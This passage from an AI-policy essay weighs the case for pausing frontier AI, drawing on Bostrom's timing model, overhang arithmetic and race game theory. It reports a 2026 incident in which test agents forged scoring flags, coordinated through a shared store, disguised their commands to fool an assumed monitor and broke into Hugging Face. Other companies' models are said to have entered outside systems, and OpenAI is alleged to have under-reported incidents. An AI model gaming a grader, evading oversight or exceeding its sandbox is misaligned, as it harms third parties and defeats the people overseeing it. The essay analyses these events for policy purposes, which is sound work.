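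Her reasoning still has some force. If stronger models always make better subjects, there will always be a reason to wait before pausing. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) responds that, in most of his scenarios, the best policy is to pause for months or a few years once developers have a system that is ready to become superintelligent but have not yet deployed it widely. He expects a "safety windfall" at that stage, because developers could spend weeks or months probing the system itself and using its abilities to speed up safety work. Progress would continue fairly fast for perhaps another year and then slow as the easier problems ran out. Pausing too early might even do harm, because people would conclude that the pause had been pointless and refuse the next one.

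Bostrom's proposal is difficult to carry out because developers would have to recognise the moment to pause and keep the system contained while they studied it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. If containment fails with models that are merely good at hacking, relying on a closed environment to test something close to superintelligence looks risky. This is a reason to pause earlier than Bostrom suggests, although researchers could then learn less.

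Belrose was also more optimistic than most about alignment. Developers can read and change every number inside a neural network, which nobody can do with a human brain. Training adjusts all the numbers towards the behaviour it rewards, so she thought it would very likely remove a secret plan to do harm. Training can only remove what it penalises, so the Hugging Face attack does not refute her view. But agents that attack a grader show that a company can reward behaviour it does not want.

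### The jump when a pause ends

Belrose's other main objection is that a pause would lead to a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ended. Chips would keep improving while governments restricted training, and afterwards companies could immediately train much larger models. People in the field call this stored-up potential an overhang. Belrose considers sudden jumps the main source of catastrophic risk from AI, because they leave little time to notice and correct faults, and because people can't use a well-tested model to help align a vastly more capable successor.

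Her figures came from the price-performance of chips, which doubled every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, chips would give 16 times as much computation for the money after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after twenty years. But Amodei has a pause of one or two years in mind, and chips would improve by only about 32% in one year and 74% in two. During a short pause, the bigger worries are that companies would stockpile chips and improve their algorithms.

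Suppose that, without a pause, companies would quadruple the compute in their largest training runs every year, and that better algorithms would triple what they got out of each unit of compute every year. If the government halted only training runs for a year, the largest runs afterwards could use twelve times as much effective compute as those before the halt. If it also stopped research on algorithms, the increase would be fourfold. If it stopped the building of data centres as well, there would be little increase. Chipmakers might also invest less if they expected a long pause, which would reduce the increase further.

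Evidence from 2026 strengthens the objection to pauses that cover only training. In Lifland's model, Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining barely slows progress because research continues. AI now does some of that research. In 2023, engineers who could not train a bigger model would have had to improve the algorithms mostly by hand. Today, a company could have thousands of agents work on them throughout the pause and have a much better design ready when it ended.

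The objection is weaker against designs that stop the research too. The temporary halt that Lifland and colleagues suggest would leave no compute for experiments on new algorithms, so engineers could still think of ideas but couldn't test much. A government could also end the pause in steps. To spread a twelvefold increase over a year, it would let training runs grow a little less than twofold every three months and require tests each time. Belrose had already argued that a phase-out would not fully solve the problem, since the legal limit would still rise faster than hardware would have improved without a pause. She also doubted that politicians would design one carefully.

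A jump in capabilities after a pause would not normally take companies beyond the point they would have reached without the pause. But people would lose the chance to use, study and adapt to the intermediate models. Whether a pause is worth that loss depends on how much researchers learn during it. Halting training while everything else continues looks like the worst option.

### How quickly people and organisations adapt

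People other than safety researchers might also need more time. Amodei wants society to have a say in how people use AI, and public deliberation is slow. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the pace of AI's effects on society will depend more on human and organisational change than on progress in capabilities. Two of them had developed this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where they compared AI with electricity and the internet, which they call "normal" even though both transformed the world.

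Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of safety risks and regulation. People who expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly tend to ignore the trials, while those who want to protect existing institutions cite them without considering how they could change. Kapoor and colleagues would instead ask how to make drug testing faster.

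Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time to shape a technology's effects, but they object to treating slower capability growth as the main way of keeping society safe, as some of the industry's harshest critics do. They think those critics and many AI chief executives both assume that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle to transforming society. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and they would put more effort into resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, which they call the most neglected defence.

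If AI's effects depend on how quickly institutions adopt it, the benefits and harms of a pause would both be smaller than its supporters and opponents expect. Hospitals, courts and schools are still adapting to the models they already have, and could continue to do so during a pause. A year without new models might delay a cure by much less than a year if the cure would have spent that year in trials anyway. The argument is weaker for dangers that don't depend on institutions adopting AI, such as a swarm of agents breaking into a company's servers.

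### The cost of delay

Some people who want to slow AI development also have personal reasons to want its benefits soon. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years.

Bostrom has tried to quantify the harm of delaying superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and he assumes that a safe superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that is fatal without treatment. In his simplest model, people alive today have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence went well, medicine would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it went badly, everyone would die at once. Launching then raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400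 is greater than 40, where x is the probability of disaster, which is true for any x below about 97%.

Few people would take that bet, and the model leaves out the option of waiting until the odds improve. Bostrom's next model includes it. Let p₀ be the probability that a launch today would kill everyone, and let safety research reduce that probability at a continuous rate r. The annual risk of death from ordinary causes is m₀ = 1/40 before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The best time to wait is

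t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

and if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best policy is to launch at once. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, r is about 0.105, the bracket comes to about 1.07 and the best delay is about eight months. In words, the rule is to keep waiting while another year lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than the year costs in ordinary deaths.

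Some of the results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* are as follows:

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

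The optimal wait in this model depends as much on the speed of safety research as on the danger. If the risk today is 20% and research halves it every year, the optimal wait is 2.6 years, by which time the risk is about 3%. If research lowers the risk by only a tenth each year, the optimal wait is eight months, and the risk at launch is still nearly 19%. The model therefore gives little support for a short pause to people who think alignment will take decades. Under their assumptions, the best choice is either a very long wait or none at all, depending on how dangerous they think a launch would be.

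Several of the model's assumptions make an early launch look better. The model spreads deaths evenly over the 40 years, so that 2.5% of people die in every year of waiting. The actual figure is about 0.8%, or 62 million deaths a year, so the model overstates the deaths during a short delay roughly threefold. It also gives the year 3000 the same weight as next year. When Bostrom discounts the future by 3% a year, the best delay for a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year rises from zero to 29 years. And if clinical trials hold up new treatments, as Kapoor and colleagues expect, the medical benefits would arrive gradually after a launch.

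The largest omission is future generations, which Bostrom deliberately leaves out by counting only people who are alive now. Extinction would prevent those generations from existing, and he notes that if they are counted, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they make extinction less likely. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighed the risk of launching superintelligence against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. It found that accepting a risk of a few percent could easily be rational for humanity, and that selfish actors who valued their own survival should accept more.

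In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the accelerationism he sees in Bostrom's paper abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström is 58, so by Bostrom's reasoning he has more to gain from an early launch than most people. Bostrom says that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy. He sums up with the phrase "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning moving quickly towards the capability and being ready to slow down before deploying it.

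He also considers a version in which nobody knows the true risk but safety tests give some information about it. The best plan is then for developers to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, with no fixed date. Extra time is worth more when it allows testing that can change the launch decision.

### When a pause would pay

A simple test puts the benefits and costs side by side. A pause pays if

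(fall in the probability of catastrophe × its cost) > (benefits delayed) + (probability of abuse × its cost).

Abuse here means officials using the power to pause for purposes other than safety, such as punishing a company or strengthening their own control over the country.

The following illustration uses invented numbers for a one-year pause, with all losses in millions of lives or their equivalent. A catastrophe that killed everyone would be a loss of 8,000. The delay would lose 31, assuming advanced AI would have prevented half of a year's deaths. Serious abuse of the power counts as a quarter as bad as the catastrophe, or 2,000. The two cases differ only in how much the pause reduces the danger and how likely abuse is.

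| | Favourable case | Unfavourable case |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the probability of catastrophe | 3 percentage points | 0.5 percentage points |
| Value of that fall | 240 | 40 |
| Benefits delayed | 31 | 31 |
| Probability of abuse | 2% | 5% |
| Expected cost of abuse | 40 | 100 |
| Total cost | 71 | 131 |
| Does the pause pay? | Yes | No |

A reasonable person could hold either set of beliefs. In the unfavourable case, the pause would still be better than no pause, by 40 to 31, if nobody could abuse the power, but any probability of abuse above 0.45% would make it worse. In the favourable case, the pause is worth having until the probability of abuse passes about 10%. A country could tolerate a higher risk of abuse in exchange for a more effective pause.

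Counting future generations does not settle the question either. Suppose doing so makes extinction ten times as bad. The unfavourable pause then has a benefit of 400, well above the 131. But if the abuse led to a permanent tyranny, its expected harm would also grow tenfold, to 1,000, and the pause would fail the test again. A permanent pause would also change the sum, because AI's benefits would be lost instead of delayed.

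The hardest number to estimate is the fall in the probability of catastrophe. If a badly designed pause ended in a sudden jump, the probability could rise instead, and no safeguard against abuse would then make the policy worthwhile. The estimate also depends on what would have happened without the pause. If companies would have slowed down by themselves, some of the fall of 3 percentage points would have happened without any new government power and should not be counted as a benefit of the pause.

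## Do AI companies race recklessly?

The third premise in the case for a pause is that AI companies will not slow down enough by themselves. Critics of the industry often go further and say that the companies race recklessly. This charge combines three claims: the companies race, meaning that each moves faster than it would without rivals; racing makes their work less safe; and they are reckless, meaning that their managers know of a serious risk and disregard it.

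Few people in the industry deny that there is a race. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Amodei agreeing with Hassabis at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that he would prefer a pause if every competitor joined. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Both men were apparently moving faster than they would have if they could have set the pace for everyone.

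Recklessness is much harder to show than racing, because it depends on what managers knew and what they did about it. A serious accident does not prove recklessness, since careful companies have accidents too.

The case for government action can hold even if AI companies are not reckless. Suppose a safety measure would cost a company $30 million and prevent $60 million of expected harm, of which $20 million would fall on the company itself. A manager who counts only the company's own losses will not pay for the measure. She may have studied the risk closely and hidden nothing, but society is $30 million worse off than if she had paid. Economists call harm that falls on other people an externality, and governments regulate factory smoke for this reason without first showing that factory owners are reckless.

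*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies the idea to three AI companies. A catastrophe would ruin all three, but when each company chooses its speed, it counts only its own loss, which is a third of the industry's. None counts the harm to the public.

Whether companies are reckless still affects which policy would work. Careful companies that race only because of competition should welcome a rule that also binds their rivals, and officials could give some weight to what these careful companies report. If companies are reckless, inspectors would have to check everything.

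### How competition can reduce safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team receives a random capability c between 0 and μ, then chooses a level of safety s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. The winner's project ends in disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

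A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, it thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. The cost is the extra risk in cases where it would have won anyway. With n teams in the same position, that cost is ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

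s = μ/(en),

or at complete safety if μ/(en) is 1 or more. More teams make each one less careful because a team that will probably lose anyway has less to lose by taking risks. Less enmity makes teams more careful. So does a higher μ, because differences in skill then matter more than anything a team can gain by skimping on precautions.

The model's formulas give the following probabilities of disaster when e = 1 and μ = 2:

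| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this example, going from two teams to five raises the risk regardless of what the teams know. More surprisingly, information about capabilities also raises it. A team that knows it is weak will cut safety to make up for it. When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable team always wins, but it can take full precautions and still win only if it is far enough ahead of the second. A close race is therefore dangerous, but teams that can't tell whether the race is close don't cut safety in response.

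Both results have exceptions. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, adding teams lowers the risk, because only weak teams take chances and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. In this model, the risk is always lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. But when enmity is low and skill matters little, knowing every team's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own.

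Publishing how capable each company's internal models are could make the race more dangerous, if the 2013 model's result about information applied to today's companies. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds the opposite in a model where two companies can change speed at any time. A company that can hide its internal capabilities until it releases a product can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it has more reason to break an understanding to go slowly. In the 2013 model, each team chooses its safety level once and can never respond to the others. AI companies release new models every few months and watch one another closely, so the 2026 model seems closer to their situation, at least until one of them has a decisive lead.

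Gan has tried to estimate how much competition speeds up AI development. His scenario, taken largely from the AI Futures Project, starts with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing companies make this transition in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the share of compute they all devoted to research, based on the companies' own joint interests, the transition would take 69 months and the risk would fall to about 6%. When Gan starts from a risk of 25% instead, the rule lowers it to about 4%.

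Gan assumes how fast companies race and then works out how strong the competition must be to explain that speed, so these figures are not evidence that companies race. He also assumes that slower progress leaves more time for useful safety research. In Gan's model, the danger and the rivalry act together, so companies that ignored most of the danger but had no prize to win would go much more slowly than companies that faced both pressures.

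There is little direct evidence about behaviour. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of volunteers play a racing game and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In each round, a player could make a safe move of one step or an unsafe move of one and a half steps. Unsafe moves also had a higher immediate payoff, but they raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game.

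The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The planned tests supported neither prediction. In a later search for other patterns, the researchers found that players were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had done so, and when they were behind rather than ahead. This fits the idea of a race to the bottom, in which each company cuts safety because it expects its rivals to do so. But the researchers found these patterns after their predictions had failed, so a new experiment is needed to confirm them. The volunteers also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI company's mistakes can hurt everyone.

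### When a promise is enough

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that whether this description fits depends on how dangerous the technology is. Two worked examples show why.

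In a simple example with invented numbers, two equally matched companies can each pause or race to build superintelligence. If both pause, each gets 0. If one wins the race safely, it gains 10 and the other loses 10. If the winner's AI escapes control, both lose 90. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. The chance that the AI escapes control is the same whether one company races or both do.

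Suppose first that the chance of disaster is 5%. A company that races alone has an expected payoff of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5, and its rival has an expected payoff of −14. If both race, the chances of winning and losing cancel out, leaving only the risk of disaster, so each has an expected payoff of −4.5. The first number in each cell is Company A's payoff.

| 5% chance of disaster | Company B pauses | Company B races |
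|---|---|---|
| **Company A pauses** | 0, 0 | −14, 5 |
| **Company A races** | 5, −14 | −4.5, −4.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If B pauses, A gets 5 by racing and 0 by pausing. If B races, A gets −4.5 by racing and −14 by pausing. A races either way, and so does B, so they each get −4.5 when they could have had 0 if both had paused. A promise to pause doesn't help, because a company that believed its rival's promise would still race.

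Enforcement helps. A fine of 10 for racing would make pausing the better choice whatever the rival did. A fine of 6 would remove a company's temptation to race while its rival paused, but a company that expected its rival to race would still race too.

Now raise the chance of disaster to 20% and leave everything else alone.

| 20% chance of disaster | Company B pauses | Company B races |
|---|---|---|
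| **Company A pauses** | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
| **Company A races** | −10, −26 | −18, −18 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will settle for a rabbit if they don't trust one another. A prefers to pause if B pauses, because 0 is better than −10, but still prefers to race if B races. The companies can therefore get stuck in a race that neither wants. Credible assurance that the other has paused is enough to get them out, because neither then gains by cheating.

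The change happens when the chance of disaster passes W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the loss from a disaster. In this example the threshold is 10/(10 + 90), or 10%. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that Amodei and Musk have both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more, so by their own estimates they may be in a stag hunt. A reader of the essay objected that people running AI projects may value winning far more than the example assumes, since superintelligence might save them from ageing and death. If winning were as good as disaster is bad, the threshold would be 50%.

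Even in a stag hunt, companies need a good deal of trust. If the chance of disaster is 20%, a company should pause if it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to pause. If the chance of disaster is 12%, that threshold rises to 81%. Coordinating a pause also gets harder with more companies. If a company has five rivals and each is 90% likely to pause, independently of the others, the chance that all five pause is only 59%.

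Companies may also disagree about the danger, and the most optimistic one can lead the others to race. If company A believes the first table and company B believes the second, A will race whatever B does, and B, knowing this, will race too.

Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar conclusion in their July paper. When the risk is low compared with the profits, a company keeps going whatever its rival does, and when the risk is high it wants to stop if the rival stops. They add that if companies are too slow to learn whether a rival has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes. Better monitoring can also backfire when companies trust each other only moderately, because each may wait to see the other stop first.

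A signed joint statement is therefore not enough to assure companies that their rivals will pause. Outsiders would need to verify the pause quickly enough for other companies to act on the findings. If the situation really is a prisoner's dilemma, or if one important company believes it is, somebody would also have to enforce the pause.

### Katja Grace's doubts about the arms race

The AI researcher Katja Grace has argued for years that people are too quick to call AI development an arms race. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) compares three games. In an ordinary arms race, each side is better off building weapons. In what she calls a suicide race, everyone loses everything if anybody builds, so nobody has a reason to. Between them is a "safety-or-suicide race", in which building might destroy everyone. Her example, with a 50% chance of destruction, is a stag hunt, in which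 each player wants to do whatever the other does.

Grace also questions whether a safety-minded company should speed up when its rival is already racing. In her example, misaligned AI has a 7% chance of causing doom, the rival puts no effort into safety, and half the benefit of one side's safety work carries over to the other. Under her model, the safer company should still put everything into safety, even though this leaves it no chance of winning, because making the rival's system safer is worth more than a chance to win with an unsafe one. She warns that the model probably isn't very good and that the answer depends heavily on its assumptions.

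*AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) distinguishes how people behave from what is in their interest. Companies are plainly racing, but that doesn't show that racing is wise, even for a selfish company. Grace imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. She said in TIME that the winner of the AI race may be advanced AI itself.

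Her argument weakens one of the industry's main excuses, that a company must take risks because others will take them anyway. A company that says this has to show that winning a dangerous race is better than helping to stop it. Her argument also suggests that information could achieve some of what regulation would, since companies that understood the danger would have less reason to race.

But companies also care about outcomes other than extinction. A company earns revenue from a better model as soon as the model is released, while customers, competitors and strangers bear much of the damage from an accident short of extinction. The worst accident of 2026, for example, was of this kind and harmed another company. For such accidents, the incentives look much more like a prisoner's dilemma, even if the threat of extinction creates a stag hunt.

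### The break-in at Hugging Face

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the agents' behaviour. On 8 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a particular weakness and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and the agents given them began to look for ways to cheat.

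OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they all fetched software from the same internal store. Some found traces of other agents there and began posting messages there for one another. About 1,200 agents used the store to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to forge the flags. They thought the automatic scorer would also read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had cheated, so they organised large projects to fool it. METR found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and only secondarily, if at all, to steal answers. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never built a check of the transcripts, and the forged flags would have been enough. The agents also learned to disguise the commands they ran. About 7% of the transcripts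 METR evaluated contained such disguises, all on a small scale.

According to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, the models "were told to hack" but not to break into another company's servers. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own test. According to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), someone had alerted the FBI before OpenAI noticed.

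This is strong evidence that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate. The company had deliberately asked a very large number of capable agents to hack, given them a shared system through which they could communicate, and not watched closely enough to see what they did over several days. The evidence does not settle whether OpenAI was reckless. METR investigated the agents' behaviour, but not OpenAI's own inquiry, earlier incidents during training or a later break-in to OpenAI's infrastructure. Its three investigators spent six days at the company and relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts, because there were far too many for people to read.

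The best evidence of recklessness is a New York Times report, described by Axios in Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, at least some senior people had a chance to act and didn't. How reckless this was depends largely on how specific the warnings were. Ignoring a general complaint that security needs more staff is less serious than ignoring an engineer who says that agents can reach the internet from a supposedly closed test.

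Like OpenAI, other companies have lost control of tests. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta has also disclosed an incident. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies, and Google confirmed that its models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

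In its own assessment, also from September, Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration for connecting its four tests to the internet. It had told the models that they were in a simulation, but it still judged their behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment.

OpenAI can argue that the problem behind these incidents must be technically difficult, since four companies with different managers all had it. A critic can answer that all four ran dangerous tests before they knew how to contain them, as one would expect if competition were pushing them all in the same direction. This supports the claim that racing reduces safety but does not prove it, since even a company without rivals might have made these mistakes. Timing matters more in judging recklessness, because after July every company knew that a hacking test could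 escape, and so has much less excuse for failing to check its own.

Outside testers have also found gaps in the systems that companies use to monitor their AI agents.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. The complaint effectively accuses the company of recklessness, though it does not always use that word. AFP's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes its allegation that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested its technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public". NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security.

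The most damaging allegation is about disclosure. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had told the public about only 27. Some of the incidents may have been trivial, and companies have good reasons to keep some security details secret. But a company that asks the public to rely on its own safety reports can't expect much trust if it leaves out most of the failures.

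OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state was singling out one company for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He also listed steps OpenAI has taken since, such as publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). These steps are better evidence of how OpenAI will behave in future than of what it knew in July.

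The state relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public-nuisance law, which deals with interference with rights that a whole community shares. A practice can be unfair under the competition law without being reckless. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the alleged violations.

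He also asks for a penalty of $2,500 from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, for every violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total $400,000, a tiny sum for a company that was seeking a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. The court could count many more violations, such as one for each customer OpenAI misled, but the orders and the loss of profits would probably still matter more.

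The allegations remain unproven. A trial may make public the internal emails and warnings that outsiders would need to judge whether OpenAI's managers were reckless. A settlement might force the company to change without establishing whether they were.

### Signs of care

Some of OpenAI's behaviour after July is hard to reconcile with simple recklessness. It stopped training for two weeks and said in August that it would slow the development of its models while it overhauled its research and training systems. It also invited METR to investigate while its own investigation was still under way. When METR's investigators pointed out gaps in the evidence, OpenAI asked them back twice and gave them more evidence, including over a thousand unredacted transcripts.

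METR took no fee for this work, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, but METR says that nothing important was removed without an explicit note. METR also admits that it worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its decisions about the draft, but it stands by its findings. Any evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill for access will have this problem, and a law that guaranteed access would reduce it.

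Companies have since made such access more regular. In September, Amodei promised that embedded evaluators would be able to check Anthropic's training methods as well as its finished models, and to report incidents. In October, Anthropic said that it had given six METR staff this kind of access. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They may publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. These arrangements are voluntary, and no law would stop the companies from ending them.

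Anthropic also publishes reports on the risks from its own models. METR reviewed part of one in October and agreed, as its best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned Anthropic models was low in July 2026, though it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. So Anthropic was probably not taking a large risk of catastrophe in July, but that reason gets weaker as its models become more capable.

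Anthropic pays for evaluators and publishes reports that others can criticise, which counts against the charge of recklessness, because a reckless company would prefer not to know about the dangers. Critics can point out that, as Basu reports, Anthropic wrote in its share prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and carried on building it. The prospectus shows that the company knows about the danger but gives little indication of whether it disregards that danger. Listing every conceivable risk to investors is also a normal legal precaution.

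Amodei goes further and says that competition can make the whole industry safer, which he calls a "race to the top". A company that works carefully and still succeeds can show others that they can adopt responsible practices too, and competitors can copy its published safety methods. He says that when people join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies usually become much more interested in the practice, and customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

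This mechanism is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce and companies compete hard to hire them. It should work best for practices that recruits can see and care about. It seems weaker for expensive internal precautions, such as delaying a training run for three months, when a rival gains an advantage by not copying them.

Amodei admits a tension in his strategy, since a company that leads the field has more influence but also speeds the field up. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is therefore running two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards better safety, and that others feel pressure to join both. He thinks this is a bad trade-off if even Anthropic's standards are far too low. Since Amodei accepts that a company can set an example without being first, Mowshowitz sees less need to lead. He also suspects that some recruits praise a safety practice to seem a good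 fit for Anthropic.

Gan's model gives a rough estimate of how much one company's restraint would reduce the risk. If one of the three companies slowed to the coordinated pace, its rivals would cut the share of compute they use for research from 50% to 35%, and the risk would fall from 75% to 57%. That is only 27% of the reduction that a rule for all three would achieve. The model leaves out the influence on recruits and customers that Amodei's argument relies on, so it may underestimate the effect of one company's example. But that influence would have to be very strong for one company's restraint to reduce the risk as much as a rule for all three.

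### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Five of the companies develop AI models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI), and the sixth was Nvidia. Despite the title, it is about frontier AI in general, since Trump uses "super intelligence" as his term for AI. The accord describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

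1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment, including dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. Companies should also make sure that models don't break into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the response.

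The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord contains no penalties and creates no new legal duties, though it says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Mascellino reports that Trump called it morally binding and said that companies should police themselves. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu, while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

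The accord addresses several of the failures behind the Hugging Face incident. A separate team assigned to test the controls might have noticed the shared software store, and a board committee might have heard warnings that executives had dismissed. The accord is also some evidence that companies will accept outside scrutiny if their main competitors do too, as expected in a stag hunt. But audits give companies little assurance about their rivals unless somebody publishes or shares the results, and the accord doesn't require publication.

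The accord also leaves each company free to go as fast as it likes, so Gan argues that it will not slow the race. In his model, if every company raised the share of compute it used for safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to about 54%. The risk would fall further, but the companies respond to the extra safety by raising the share of compute they use for capabilities research from 50% to 75%. With the same share for safety and a common limit on capabilities research, the risk would be about 4%. Companies therefore use some of the benefit of better precautions to go faster. The exact figures depend on Gan's scenario, but this behaviour is familiar, and a regulator who requires only audits should expect some of it.

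### Whether voluntary promises survive pressure

Some companies made more demanding promises before 2026. In September 2023, Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy in which it promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its safety measures. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while competitors pressed ahead. Under the new policy, Anthropic would consider delaying development if it led the field and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

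OpenAI added a similar escape clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It promised to check first that the overall danger had changed, to announce publicly that it was relaxing them, and to remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions are useful, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

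In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to a new team working on the alignment of superintelligence, over four years. It disbanded the team less than a year later, and Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to that share.

Companies have kept other commitments, at least so far. OpenAI did halt training in the summer. Basu writes that Altman also delayed the company's stock-market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". On the day of that report, though, OpenAI was launching products designed to make AI more independent and was reportedly trying to raise at least $30 billion from private investors, so the delay did not free it from pressure to grow. Amodei says Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic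 sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says it doesn't always do so.

On this record, companies keep their promises more reliably when doing so delays them by a few weeks than when it might make them fall behind in the race. Anthropic's change of policy is the clearest case, because the company gave competition as its reason. It was hardly reckless to say openly that it would no longer stop alone, and if the race is a stag hunt, refusing to pause while others race is sensible. But in that situation, companies that take the danger seriously need someone else to make their rivals stop too.

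## The objection that pause powers give governments too much discretion

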